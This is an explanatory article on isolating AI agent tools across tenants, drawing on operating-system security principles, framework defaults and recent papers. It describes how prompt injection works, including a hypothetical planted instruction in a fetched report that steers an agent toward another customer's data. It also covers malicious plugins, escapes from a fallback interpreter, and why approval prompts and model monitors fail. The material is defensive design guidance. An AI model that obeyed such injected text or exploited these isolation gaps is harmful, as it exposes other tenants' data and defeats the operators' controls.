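# Isolating the tools of AI agents: operating-system and multi-tenant sandboxing principles in practice

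## Tools, tenants and the isolation ideas inherited from operating systems

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and calls tools in a loop to reach a goal. The tools are ordinary software, such as a function that queries a database, a shell that runs code, a mail client or a browser. A crew is a group of agents with different roles that work on one task and pass results to each other. Companies often run crews for many customers at once on the same system. Each customer is a tenant, whose data and work must stay separate from those of the other tenants.

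Keeping tenants apart became a problem for operating systems when one machine first served many people, and for cloud platforms when they began renting out parts of one server to many customers. Both rely on an isolation boundary, which code can cross only through a checked interface. Whether agents can use the same idea depends on how they work, which is easiest to see by following one request.

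### One request through the loop

In a hypothetical setup, a company uses three agents to serve 50 customers, its tenants. A researcher gathers material, a coder writes and runs analysis scripts, and a reporter writes up the result and sends it. All three run in one Python process. The company holds four resources for each tenant: workspace files, database rows, a mailbox, and agent memory, which consists of notes the agents keep between sessions. A session is one continuous piece of work for one tenant. That makes 50 × 4 = 200 pairs of tenant and resource.

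Customer 17 asks an agent to compare third-quarter sales with the industry's and send a summary by mail. The agent runtime, the ordinary software around the model, first assembles the model's input. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces this step in open-source agents. The runtime combines the session's history, relevant memory and descriptions of the available tools into a system prompt, then adds the customer's message after it. The model receives these as a list of messages.

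If the task needs a tool, the text that the model returns contains a tool call, which gives the tool's name and arguments, such as `query_sales` with `customer_id` 17 and `quarter` 3. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never runs anything on its own. The runtime parses the request, runs the function, appends the result to the message list and sends the whole list back to the model. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools or the runtime reaches a step limit. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes essentially the same sequence. A few tools, such as web search, can run on the model provider's servers instead, but according to Anthropic the vast majority of tool traffic goes to functions that the customer's application defines and runs.

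A check can therefore run after the model writes a call and before the runtime carries it out. Less conveniently, the loop also turns every tool result into model input, so sales figures, a web page and an incoming email all join the same list as the company's instructions and the customer's request.

### Why the arguments are untrusted

The call may be wrong even if customer 17 is honest. Suppose the researcher fetches an industry report from the web containing a planted instruction to add customer 23's sales to the comparison. If the model follows it, the next call will have `customer_id` 23. This is prompt injection, in which the model treats attacker-written text in its input as an instruction. The injection is direct when the text arrives in the user's own message and indirect when it arrives in material the agent reads while working.

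*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) groups prompt injection with SQL injection, in which a website pastes a visitor's input into a database command and the database executes part of that input. Programmers cured SQL injection with parameterized queries, which fix the structure of the command before the input goes in, rather than by getting better at spotting malicious input. That remedy needs a grammar that separates commands from data. Natural language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

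Models have become much more resistant to prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5: no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, and a 2.0 percent success rate after 15 attempts in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, compared with 5.5 percent for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. These results are good, but a shared system needs lower rates. Zero successes in 129 trials are compatible with a true rate of about 2 percent. If an attacker made 15 attempts against each of the 50 customers, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent, assuming the 2.0 percent rate carried over and the outcomes were independent.

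Attacks are also more likely to succeed when attackers can try repeatedly. Narisetty and colleagues cite results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, in coding environments, where attack success rose from 4.7 percent at one attempt to 63.0 percent at a hundred. They also cite work in which attackers who adapted to the defense broke most of twelve published defenses more than 90 percent of the time. Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing injection tools aimed at agents.

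A model can name the wrong customer in a tool call without any attacker involved. Models sample their output, so the same prompt can produce different calls, and a session that mentions several customers by number gives the model chances to copy the wrong one. OpenAI's "strict mode" makes arguments conform to the declared format, which is useful but doesn't prevent this error, since 23 is as well-formed a customer number as 17. OpenAI also advises against having the model fill in arguments that the application already knows, which is more relevant here because the runtime knows which customer opened the session. Checking a number that the model supplies protects less than it seems to. In trials by Baig, Gillani and colleagues, reported in *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026), a tool with a correctly validated tenant parameter served all 26 out-of-scope requests that the models made.

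Many agents also load extensions, including third-party "skills", which are packaged instructions that sometimes come with code, and plugins, which run inside the runtime itself. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites counts of more than 1,184 malicious skills in the official marketplace of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. In the paper's own tests, malicious plugins succeeded every time on every unhardened set-up, whichever model was in use. This is as one should expect, because a plugin inside the runtime already has the runtime's access, however well the model resists bad instructions.

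Pirch and colleagues treat the model as completely untrusted, as an operating system treats a user who might have fallen for a phishing email. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) reach much the same conclusion from probability. A check that correctly refuses 99 percent of the time still fails 1 percent of the time, and an attacker can search for those failures. Training a model to resist injection is still worth doing because it makes incidents rarer, but it doesn't limit how much one incident can expose.

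### Many users on one machine

Time-sharing systems, which let many people at terminals use one computer at once, raised the same difficulty. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) called the new threat the malicious user. Earlier defenses had put a barrier around the machine and everyone cleared to use it, but the malicious user is already inside that barrier, with a legitimate account and the right to run programs.

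*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes the basic hardware remedy. A special register holds two numbers, a base and a bound. If the base is 40,000 and the bound is 10,000, the running program can access only the 10,000 memory locations starting at 40,000, and the hardware checks every reference. To prevent the program from changing these limits, the processor also has a privileged state bit, and the register accepts new values only while that bit is on. One program, the supervisor, runs with the bit on. Any other program can turn it on only through an instruction that simultaneously transfers control to the supervisor at a predetermined entry point.

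The supervisor is now called the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls hardware and checks programs' requests. A request through the planned entry point is called a system call. A process is a running program with its own memory and open files, and it can affect other processes only through channels that the kernel provides. Cloud computing repeated this arrangement one level below the operating system. Each customer gets a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own processor, memory and storage, and many virtual machines share one physical server. Anderson had already proposed exploring this "shared machine" design as an alternative to a single secure operating system for everyone.

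The crew serves all 50 customers from one process, and the kernel grants access by process. When a script written by the coder opens customer 23's folder during customer 17's session, the kernel allows it because the process has to serve customer 23 as well. Process isolation therefore separates the 50 customers as a group from other processes, but not from one another. A tool call's reach is the number of tenant-resource pairs it can read or change if it is compromised. For a call that runs code in this process, the reach is 200, although customer 17's request needed at most 4.

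### Five design principles

Saltzer and Schroeder conceded that nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, and offered eight principles for making flaws fewer and less serious. Five of these principles matter most for agents' tools.

| Principle | Rule | Example with a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Each program and user has only the access its job needs | The reporter's mail tool can send from customer 17's mailbox and cannot open the database |
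| Complete mediation | Every access to every object passes a check | The same check applies whether the file tool or a script opens the file |
| Fail-safe defaults | Access requires a rule that grants it | A query that arrives with no customer attached returns an error, not every row |
| Least common mechanism | Users have as little machinery in common as possible | Customer 17's scripts get their own interpreter and temporary folder |
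| Economy of mechanism | Protection code stays small and simple | One short function decides on every tool call |

Fail-safe defaults make mistakes easier to notice. An error in a list of permissions tends to make the system refuse something legitimate, and a user complains within the day, whereas an error in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through unnoticed. Economy of mechanism matters because normal use does not exercise improper access paths, so ordinary testing misses them. Someone has to read the code line by line to find them, so the code must be short.

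A single Python process violates least common mechanism more than any other principle. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that every shared mechanism, especially one involving shared variables, is a potential path for information between users. Caches, global variables and database connection pools in the crew's process are all such mechanisms. Some sharing is still sensible. *Securing the Agent* proposes that all tenants use one model and that isolation apply to the text fed into it, since a separate model for each tenant would multiply the cost by the number of tenants.

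The principles also describe recent failures fairly well. Christodorescu and colleagues matched each of 11 real attacks on agents to the classical principles it violated. A data theft through Microsoft Copilot, for example, violated both least privilege and complete mediation. However, matching an attack to a principle afterwards is easier than predicting the attack. The 1975 paper also presents the principles as warnings, not absolute rules.

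### The reference monitor

Complete mediation requires what Anderson called a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference by any program to any data, program or device against a list of what the program's user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

The report applied these tests to a commercial system of the day, Honeywell's GCOS III. The hardware had a register that confined each program to its own memory. Considered as a reference monitor, this mechanism failed the second test, because programs relied on the supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the register's checking switched off. If the supervisor is considered the monitor instead, it fails the third test because of its size, 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

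A rule in the system prompt, such as an instruction to use only the current customer's data, does worse. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Ring-0 by Default* that such rules meet none of the three tests. Later text in the same message list can lead the model to abandon the rule, the model may fail to apply it, and nobody can test a language model on every possible input. *AgentKernel* (2026) adds that when the check and the decision sit in the same context, one successful injection defeats both. Li and colleagues trace the weakness to the assumption in agent designs that the model is a cooperative component, whereas an operating system allows for hostile programs.

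Moving the check into ordinary code helps only if the code covers every path. In the three coding agents that Li and colleagues tested, access checks sat in individual tools, so the shell could still make a file write that the file tool had refused. The monitor must also check each call against the customer's authority. The crew's process holds authority for all 50 customers, so checking only the process would make it a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own rights on someone else's behalf.

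Narisetty and colleagues provide some direct evidence that a monitor outside the model works. They tested Progent, which checks each tool call against explicit privilege rules, on a standard set of injection attacks. Average attack success fell from 25.8 to 4.2 percent, and an adaptive attack, written with the defense in mind, succeeded 2.6 percent of the time. These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because the agent used a small open model and the adaptive attack came from a single template.

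The sources seem to disagree about adding such protection late. Anderson saw little chance of securing a system by retrofit, whereas Narisetty and colleagues regard retrofit as solved, at least in prototype, because Progent can run as a proxy in front of an unmodified agent's tools. I think both can be right. A proxy can check every call that passes through it. In the 50-customer process, though, a script started by the coder runs with the process's own access to all 200 pairs, and once the proxy has approved the call that starts the script, it cannot control what the script does.

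## Why agent crews start with shared tools and get isolation late

It takes no unusual mistake to give the 50-customer crew a reach of 200. A few ordinary lines of Python are enough:

```python
db = connect(os.environ["DATABASE_URL"])   # rows of all 50 customers

def query_sales(customer_id, quarter):
    return db.run(SALES_QUERY, customer_id, quarter)

def run_script(code):
    return subprocess.run(["python", "-c", code], capture_output=True)

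researcher = Agent(tools=[fetch_page, query_sales])
coder      = Agent(tools=[query_sales, run_script])
reporter   = Agent(tools=[send_mail])
```

The developer writes each tool as a function and registers it once, when the program starts. The lists in the last three lines only determine which tool descriptions each agent's model receives, and are not permissions. Each tool runs as a function call inside the runtime's process, so it has access to that process's files, network and environment variables. Environment variables are settings a process receives at startup, and they often hold passwords and API keys.

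`run_script` starts a second process, but by default that process runs under the same user account, with a copy of the same environment variables and the same network access. A script from the coder can therefore read `DATABASE_URL`, open its own connection and bypass `query_sales`. If the mail password is also in the environment, the coder can send mail, even though only the reporter has `send_mail`.

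LangChain documents the same effect in Deep Agents, its package for building agents on its LangGraph framework. A developer can confine the file tools to one folder, but this "provides no security" once the agent has the local shell, because shell commands can open any path on the machine.

### What the frameworks do by default

Crew frameworks make many of these choices before the developer has thought about them, and the choices have changed quickly. In early 2025, Hugging Face's smolagents framework ran model-written code in the developer's own environment by default. The safeguard, described in Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, was a custom interpreter that refused most imports and capped the number of operations. The company conceded at the time that no local interpreter could be completely secure. Hugging Face's *Python code executors*, which covers version 1.26.0, states that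 the local interpreter "is not a security sandbox" and directs anyone with untrusted code to a remote one.

CrewAI started from a more protective design. Its *Code Interpreter* describes a tool that ran Python in a Docker container, a group of processes that has its own view of files and the network but shares the host machine's kernel. The container could still open the folder from which the crew had started. If that folder held every customer's workspace, a script could reach 50 of the 200 pairs without any credentials. CERT/CC, a US-funded center that coordinates reports of security flaws, says in *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026) that the tool switched to a restricted Python interpreter when Docker was unavailable, and that attackers could escape from it. CrewAI removed the tool in version 1.14.0. Its *Changelog* (2026) records that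 one documentation page still used the tool until September 4.

In *CodeAct in Agent Framework* (April 2026), Microsoft announced that agents in its Agent Framework, the successor to its AutoGen crew framework, could write one short program instead of making a series of separate tool calls. The program runs in a sandbox, which comes in a separate package.

| Framework | Default when an agent needs to run code | How a developer gets isolation |
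|---|---|---|
| CrewAI 1.15.21 (September 9, 2026) | No built-in code interpreter | Connect an outside sandbox service, such as E2B or Modal |
| Deep Agents 0.7.21 (undated) | No shell; files stay in the conversation's saved state | Choose a sandbox provider and configure it |
| smolagents (default as of version 1.9.2, early 2025) | Local interpreter in the developer's environment | Choose a remote executor |
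| Microsoft Agent Framework (preview, April 2026) | CodeAct is absent from the core package | Install the sandbox package |

The defaults of CrewAI and Deep Agents are fail-safe, but they leave the harder decision to developers who need code execution. In Deep Agents, the local shell works immediately, while a sandbox first requires a provider account and credentials.

These defaults also cover only code the model writes. Microsoft's *CodeAct* notes that tools called from inside the sandbox still run in the host process. If a sandboxed script calls `query_sales` with customer 23's number, the query still goes out over the shared database connection.

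### One trusted user and a cooperative model

A prototype usually has one user, the developer, who has little reason to attack it. LangChain accordingly considers the local shell appropriate for personal development where the developer trusts the agent, but not for multi-tenant systems or untrusted input. It is an inference that teams carry prototype settings into production, but one setting in the LangChain package shows how this could happen.

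LangChain's Deep Agents can keep files in a store that outlasts a conversation. A label called a namespace determines who shares them. If the developer doesn't set one, a legacy default labels the files by assistant, so all users of the same assistant share one storage area. This is harmless with one user, but a second user gets access to the first user's files by default, and no error appears. A fail-safe default would do the opposite and deny access. LangChain now tells developers to set the namespace explicitly.

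Li and colleagues argue more generally that operating systems acquired each protection in response to a specific threat. Privilege levels and separate memory were added to stop processes from interfering with each other, resource limits to stop programs from using up the machine, and signed packages to prevent tampering with software on its way to the user. Agents gained the matching functions within about three years, as a series of separate product features: a loop that calls tools, a standard tool interface, lasting memory, and installable extensions. Their designers assumed a cooperative model, so they faced no comparable pressure to add the protections.

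The paper looks for agent counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. Only 11 carry over intact, and 65 are missing, most of which are protections. This is good evidence that agents got functions before protections. The paper's explanation for that order is an interpretation, which a count of mechanisms cannot confirm.

Hugging Face's early tutorial provides some direct evidence of the cooperative assumption, though for only one framework. In it, Hugging Face argued that the known attacks on its interpreter would require a supply-chain attack, meaning that someone had tampered with the model itself, and that this was unlikely with well-known models from trusted providers. That argument leaves out prompt injection, which doesn't require tampering with the model.

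By this account, operating systems also got their protections after the threats appeared, so the lag is not unique to agents. But agent developers had textbooks describing those protections from the start. They probably delayed applying them more because of convenience and cost than because they didn't know about them.

### What sharing gains and isolation costs

Sharing makes a crew work better, at least at first. In Deep Agents' default storage, a file written by one subagent remains available to the supervising agent and all the other subagents, so the researcher can leave a table for the coder without anyone designing a way to pass it on. LangChain's *Sandboxes* describes a similar benefit when all of an assistant's conversations use one sandbox, since installed packages and copied code repositories are still there the next time. The default is one sandbox per conversation, which lacks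 that convenience.

*Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Anthropic's hosted agent service originally kept the agent loop, the session record and the code the model wrote in a single container. This allowed direct file edits, and engineers didn't have to design interfaces between services. Earlier models also couldn't decide which of several environments to send work to. Models have since become better at this, and Anthropic has separated the parts.

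Most of the reasons for moving away from the single-container design were operational. When a container failed, its session was lost. To debug a stuck session, engineers had to open a shell in a container that often held user data. Customers wanted agents to work inside their own private networks, which the design made awkward. Security was also a reason, because the model's code ran alongside the service's credentials. If other teams are similar, they may add isolation when a system becomes hard to run, which can be well after it becomes unsafe.

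Crews have also been harder to sandbox than single agents. In early 2025, smolagents could move a single agent's code into a sandbox with one setting, but the setting did not yet work for several agents together. Developers had to run a crew's whole program in the sandbox, and Hugging Face's example also passed in the access token the agents needed to call their model. This protected the developer's machine but left the agents, their code and the token in the same sandbox.

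The best-documented drawback of sandboxing is that it doesn't work on every platform. Pirch and colleagues report that Nanobot, an open-source agent, can sandbox its tools only on Linux. Its developers leave the sandbox off by default so that the same program works on Windows and macOS. Microsoft warns that its code-running tool fails if the sandbox components are not yet available for the user's platform. Sandboxes rented from a provider also cost money until someone shuts them down.

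Latency is a weaker explanation for late isolation than it seems. Sandboxes take time to start, and their measured overhead varies by type, but an agent doesn't always have to wait for one. When Anthropic moved the agent loop out of the container, the median time to first output fell by roughly 60 percent and the 95th-percentile time by more than 90 percent, because the model could start without waiting for a container and sessions that never ran code didn't need one. Microsoft reports that CodeAct roughly halves latency in representative workloads with many tool calls. That gain comes from fewer model turns, so it isn't a measure of sandbox overhead, but it shows that time saved elsewhere can outweigh that overhead.

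Once an agent has many features, adding protection becomes a separate project. Pirch and colleagues describe a class of "wrapper" products that run an existing agent inside a secured environment without changing its code. These products exist because retrofitting security into an agent is difficult and error-prone, while users want the full range of features. Nvidia's NemoClaw, for example, wraps OpenClaw. Its first code appeared in March 2026, less than four months after OpenClaw's. A wrapper of this kind protects the host from the agent, but if one wrapped agent serves all 50 customers, the wrapper does not isolate them from one another.

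### Approval prompts and unclear responsibility

An approval prompt gives a team what looks like a boundary on the first day, without any infrastructure. An example from AG2, a framework that grew out of AutoGen, runs code on the local machine and requires a person to validate each piece. Docker's *Shell Tool* runs an agent's commands in the user's environment and asks for confirmation first, unless the user starts it with `--yolo`. LangChain "strongly" recommends human review for its local shell. These vendors offer approval where there is no sandbox. Teams may put off building a sandbox because they have approvals, but this is an inference.

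Approval prompts can help a developer who watches a single agent, for example by stopping a command that would delete the wrong folder, but they do not scale to a crew with many customers. If each of the 50 customers starts four sessions a day and each session makes ten tool calls, someone has to answer 2,000 prompts a day, which takes about five and a half hours at ten seconds each. Pirch and colleagues warn of approval fatigue and of users who grant more access than they should, both familiar problems with permission requests on phones.

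When people are asked for approval less often, each approval has to cover more actions. In Microsoft's framework, one approval covers a whole CodeAct program, which may contain many tool calls. A team could have a second model do the approving, but Li and colleagues found that such a monitor received text that the agent controlled. The larger problem is that approval does not restrict access, so an approved script still runs with access to all 200 pairs.

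It can also be unclear whether the vendor or the operator is responsible for the boundary, as in the well-documented case of CrewAI's interpreter. After CERT/CC notified the company in January 2026, CrewAI replied that its documentation described the fallback and that "users requiring strict isolation should ensure Docker is available." It also acknowledged that users might expect Docker isolation throughout, and that the silent switch could leave their code less isolated than they thought. CERT/CC advised users to monitor Docker themselves. CrewAI therefore regarded isolation as the operator's job, but an operator who had read that Docker was the main option could reasonably think isolation was already in place.

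By May the company had removed the tool and was recommending outside services. That is clearer, because a developer now has to choose a sandbox knowingly. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, a feature still in beta, also makes the division explicit. The agent loop, approvals and records can stay on infrastructure the application's owner trusts, while the sandbox runs the code. Similar gaps may open inside companies, between the people who build a crew and the people who run its servers. That would fit the pattern, but it is a guess, because a vendor's reply to a security notice is weak evidence of how other organizations divide their work.

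### How many agents run their tools in isolation

Good figures for deployed agents are scarce, and the closest evidence comes from two small samples of products. Li and colleagues examined five widely used systems: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, OpenHands and AutoGPT. All five could run the whole agent in a sandbox on the host machine. The paper records whether this feature exists, but not how many users switch it on.

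Pirch and colleagues chose the open-source agent with the most GitHub stars in each of four design categories. Only NemoClaw had full sandboxing. The other three had partial sandboxing, a label that includes features a user must configure. One of them, OpenClaw, used no sandbox by default. None of the four isolated one tool's working data from another's, and in tests with mostly recommended settings, one user could obtain another user's data from all four.

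| Agent | Design category | GitHub stars, May 2026 | Sandboxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Broad functionality | 366,200 | Partial |
| Nanobot | Minimal code | 41,300 | Partial |
| NemoClaw | Wrapper | 19,900 | Full |
| IronClaw | Security-focused | 12,100 | Partial |

NemoClaw and IronClaw, the two built mainly for security, together have less than a tenth of OpenClaw's stars. Stars measure interest rather than installations, and a company may run OpenClaw inside its own sandbox. The samples therefore can't show what percentage of deployed agents run in a sandbox, but they suggest that sandboxes are widely available, often optional, and seldom designed to keep one user's work separate from another's.

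### When it makes sense to wait

Waiting to isolate tools can be the right decision. Suppose one developer runs the crew on invented sales data, in a virtual machine that holds nothing else. With only one tenant, a compromised call can reach at most 4 pairs, all of them the developer's own. If something goes wrong, the developer deletes the machine and starts again. Many prototypes never get further than this, and isolating their tools would be wasted work.

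The choice can be put as a rough comparison. Let *E* be the cost of isolating the tools now, *R* the cost of doing it later, *q* the probability that the prototype survives long enough to need it, and *D* the expected damage in the meantime. Waiting is cheaper when

*E* > *qR* + *D*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that isolation takes three days of work now or ten days later, and that the expected damage from waiting is equivalent to 0.1 days. If the prototype has a 20 percent chance of surviving, the expected total for waiting is 2.1 days, so waiting is better. At 50 percent the total is 5.1 days, so isolating now is better. The break-even point is 29 percent. A team that expects to launch its crew therefore has much less reason to wait than one trying out an idea. It can also reduce *R* with little effort by sending all tool execution through one function from the beginning, since a sandbox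 can later go behind that function.

The argument holds only if both the data and the machine are disposable, and a developer's laptop rarely is. It tends to hold API keys, source code and a browser logged in to accounts. LangChain lists exposed secrets among the risks of its local shell, even though it considers the shell appropriate for development.

Tool isolation should begin as soon as an agent crew has any one of four things: a second tenant, real credentials, third-party tools or untrusted input. A second tenant raises reach from 4 to 8, while each request still needs at most 4, and damage can fall on someone who never agreed to the experiment. Real credentials let damage spread outside the virtual machine, where deleting the machine no longer helps. Anthropic observed that an attacker who obtained its service's tokens could use them to start new, unrestricted sessions. Third-party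 tools bring outside code into the runtime, and untrusted input lets strangers influence what the model asks for.

All four conditions look like ordinary progress as they happen. A customer signs up, or a developer pastes in a production key to fix a bug, and nobody treats it as a security decision. Untrusted input usually comes first. This crew met that condition the first time its researcher fetched a page from the open web, when the crew still had a single user.

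## Deciding what must be separated from what

Isolating the tools of a crew of agents starts with listing who uses the system and what they share. A team that skips this step can put the whole crew in an excellent sandbox that doesn't separate its 50 customers from one another.

### Drawing the boundaries

The procedure has five steps:

1. List the parties: tenants, their users, sessions, agents, tools and third-party extensions.
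2. List everything that two or more parties share.
3. For each shared thing, mark each pair of parties that uses it: they may share it, may exchange through a checked channel, or must never touch through it.
4. For each checked channel, write down what may pass and which code does the checking.
5. Look for pairs marked "must never touch" that still have the thing in common. Each one is a missing boundary.

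People have to assign the marks, because the model's input may contain an attacker's text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) allows only an authorized user, an administrator or the application's developer to set policy, and does not let outside content expand permissions on its own.

The list of parties should include each instance separately, even when several share a name in the code. The crew's code has one `researcher` object, but the researcher working for customer 17 and the one working for customer 23 are two parties. If the list has only one researcher, it omits the pair that is most important to separate.

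Six kinds of party make 21 kinds of pair, including each kind paired with itself. Most pairs are quick to decide because the parties are nested. If customers 17 and 23 must always be kept separate, the same rule applies to their users and sessions, and to the agents and tools working in those sessions.

For the second step, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has a useful question. AWS's *Enforcing tenant isolation*, part of a guide by Sempf and Golding (2025), *Building multi-tenant architectures for agentic AI on AWS*, recommends finding every place where a request can access a resource and asking whether it crosses a tenant boundary. Part of the result for the 50-customer crew might look like this:

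| Parties | What they have in common | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions of customers 17 and 23 | The model | May share |
| Sessions of customers 17 and 23 | Python process, database connection, workspace folder, agent memory | Must never touch |
| Two employees of customer 17 | The customer's workspace | May share, if the customer agrees |
| Two sessions of customer 17 | The customer's agent memory | Checked channel for reviewed notes |
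| Researcher and coder in one session | Results of the research | Checked channel for a table in a fixed format |
| Coder and reporter in one session | The mail password | Must never touch |
| A third-party plugin and the runtime | Memory and credentials of the process | Must never touch |

The crew already fails two of the rows marked "must never touch", and it will fail the last one when somebody installs a plugin.

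"May share" is safe for things that hold no tenant's data and that no tenant can change, such as a read-only copy of Python's standard library. The model usually qualifies, provided that only authorized documents enter each prompt. To ensure this, *Securing the Agent* (2026) labels each document with its tenant when the system first takes it in. Sharing a model assumes that data could leak through the prompt but not through what the model has memorized. If the company trained a model on all 50 customers' mail, that model could no longer be marked "may share".

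Even when a model is safe for tenants to share, the systems around it may not be. Model servers often save work by reusing stored computations for requests that begin with the same text, and *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) warns that this can leak prompts between tenants. It warns of a similar risk with vector indexes, which find documents by similarity of meaning, when one index holds documents with different access rules.

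When users must be fully isolated from one another, the usual goal is non-interference, meaning that nothing one user does can affect another user's work. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) pursues this by giving each user a separate context, memory and record of information flows. These are all parts of the agent, so a database that every customer's tools can query still needs its own separation between customers.

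### The model as an untrusted user

The marks don't settle which component should enforce each boundary. An analogy with operating systems can help, although different analogies lead to different designs.

Pirch and colleagues compare an AI agent to an operating system in which the model is an untrusted user, the runtime is the kernel, tools are system calls, and the context (all the text the model receives) is memory. The runtime must therefore enforce its policy regardless of which tool calls the model makes, just as a kernel enforces its policy regardless of what a user types.

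The analogy also suggests checks at three boundaries. At the network boundary, a gateway controls whose messages reach the agent. The kernel boundary separates the runtime's core from what the model can access directly, such as tools and session logs. The file system boundary separates the agent from the host machine.

| Part of the agent | Operating-system counterpart | Weakness of the match |
|---|---|---|
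| Model | Untrusted user | One model acts for all 50 customers |
| Runtime | Kernel | It often runs at the same privilege level as the tools it controls |
| Tools | System calls | There are many ways to read a file, and a skill can choose among them |
| Skills | Programs | A skill describes a goal, and the model picks the tool calls at run time |
| Context | Memory | All tools' results share it, and text in it can act as an instruction |

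The first weakness matters most for this crew. A kernel checks each request against the rights of the user who made it. If the model is the user, it is the same user for all 50 customers, so a runtime that enforced this user's rights perfectly would still allow access to everything. Pirch and colleagues consider a version of this problem, noting that process isolation could also mean separating different people's chains of tool calls. The runtime would then need a separate session cache and tool workspace for each person. A multi-tenant crew needs this kind of isolation, which treats the model acting for a particular customer, such as customer 17, as the untrusted user.

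An agent's context also lacks the protections that operating systems give memory. When a shell script runs several programs, they cannot read each other's memory, and they pass results through pipes or files. An agent's tools all leave their results in one context, where the output of one can influence the next call. Operating systems can also mark a region of memory as data so that the processor will not execute it, but models have no reliable equivalent. Until they do, the safe rule is to keep one customer's text out of another customer's context.

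Christodorescu and colleagues also point out that a phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, while an agent's needs depend on the request. To post a comment on one issue in GitLab, a service for managing software projects, an agent needs write access to that issue's comment box and nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs to read it and no longer needs to write. Nobody can write this policy in advance, and inferring it from the conversation is risky because the conversation may contain an attacker's text.

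Tenant boundaries largely avoid this difficulty. No legitimate request from customer 17 needs customer 23's data, so one fixed rule covers every task. This is a good reason to draw tenant boundaries before working out task-specific permissions.

### The agent as an operating system

Li and colleagues start from the opposite position, that a deployed agent is already an operating system. It divides the host's resources among several activities, gives programs access to them through a fixed interface, and keeps state that affects later sessions. A modern coding agent does all three, unlike a simple chatbot, which does none.

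Because the paper's 116 mechanisms come from textbooks, in 19 subsystems such as files, scheduling and networking, the checklist can reveal protections that agents lack entirely, which a list built from agents' own components would miss. Each mechanism receives one of five verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | Carried over with essentially the same behavior | 11 | Reading and writing files |
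| Degraded | The function exists, but its protection depends on the model or can be bypassed | 26 | The file tool checks a path, and the shell does not |
| Missing | No counterpart | 65 | A memory limit for each task |
| Mutated | Present, but it behaves differently | 14 | Resuming a session restores its text, not its running state |
| Novel | No operating-system equivalent | 9 | Tokens, the units of text that models process, which also cost money |

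Each of the nine mechanisms judged novel also has another verdict, so the counts for the other four verdicts add up to 116. Li and colleagues consider "degraded" the most dangerous verdict because the system looks protected. A protection counts as isomorphic only if it passes Anderson's three tests for a reference monitor.

The gaps are largest where a multi-tenant crew needs the most help. Nine of the 12 file mechanisms are missing, along with five of the six for networking and all six for resource accounting. Only four protections carried over intact, and all of them act at the boundary between the agent and its host. They are virtual machines, sandboxes, separate memory for each process, and hooks, which are code that can block a tool call.

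The count of 65 is approximate. The verdicts on 84 mechanisms come from the paper's own analysis of documentation and design. Experiments covered 25 mechanisms and changed two verdicts, both from missing to degraded. If the untested verdicts changed at the same rate, at least half of the mechanisms would still be missing. The totals also give every mechanism equal weight, so the lack of a debugger counts as much as the lack of separate views of the file system.

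For five problems, the paper finds no operating-system defense that transfers, because each defense relies on a property that agents lack:

- The agent writes its own audit log, whereas a kernel keeps a record that the audited program cannot change.
- Resuming a saved session loads its history without checking where it came from.
- The time reaches the agent as text, and a tool can supply a false one.
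- Errors also arrive as text, where an operating system would return a code, so whoever controls the error message can influence the agent's next step.
- Tokens are computing capacity and money at once, and no traditional limit covers a resource that runs up a bill.

These problems are solvable, and Li and colleagues propose restoring the missing property first, for example by keeping the log outside the agent's control and having the runtime supply the time. A team can also use the five problems to find shared resources that it could easily leave off its list. If 50 customers share one log, one store of saved sessions and one token account, one customer's session could alter another's records or use up everyone's token budget.

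The two analogies make different problems easy to miss. Li and colleagues treat the model and its context as the processor and leave them out of the map, so the map cannot show that two customers' text is mixed in one context. Pirch and colleagues include the context but start from the agent's components, which makes it easier to overlook a mechanism that no agent has. Both papers study agents that people run for themselves, not a hosted service with 50 paying customers.

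### Boundaries inside a workflow

It is also possible to draw boundaries without an operating-system analogy. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, sort research on agent safety by five boundaries:

- User–agent: whether a user's text remains a request or takes control.
- Agent–tool: how the agent accesses outside capabilities.
- Agent–execution: where a decision becomes a real action.
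- Agent–agent: how agents pass on messages and work.
- System–environment: how the system handles web pages, documents and other outside content.

Each interface has a contract that sets limits on trust, authority, capability and state. Information may cross freely within those limits. The contract makes the fourth step of the procedure more precise. For the table that the researcher passes to the coder, the contract might be that the coder treats the figures as unverified (trust), takes no instructions from them (authority), may use them in calculations but not to open new connections (capability), and deletes them when the session ends (state).

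Jing and colleagues classify a failure by the first boundary that breaks. If a planted instruction in an industry report leads the researcher to query customer 23's sales, and the reporter then mails them out, the failure begins at the system–environment boundary and spreads through the others. This classification helps with diagnosis, but the first boundary to break is not always the best one to defend. Since code cannot reliably recognize every planted instruction, a more reliable defense is for the database to refuse to return customer 23's rows in customer 17's session.

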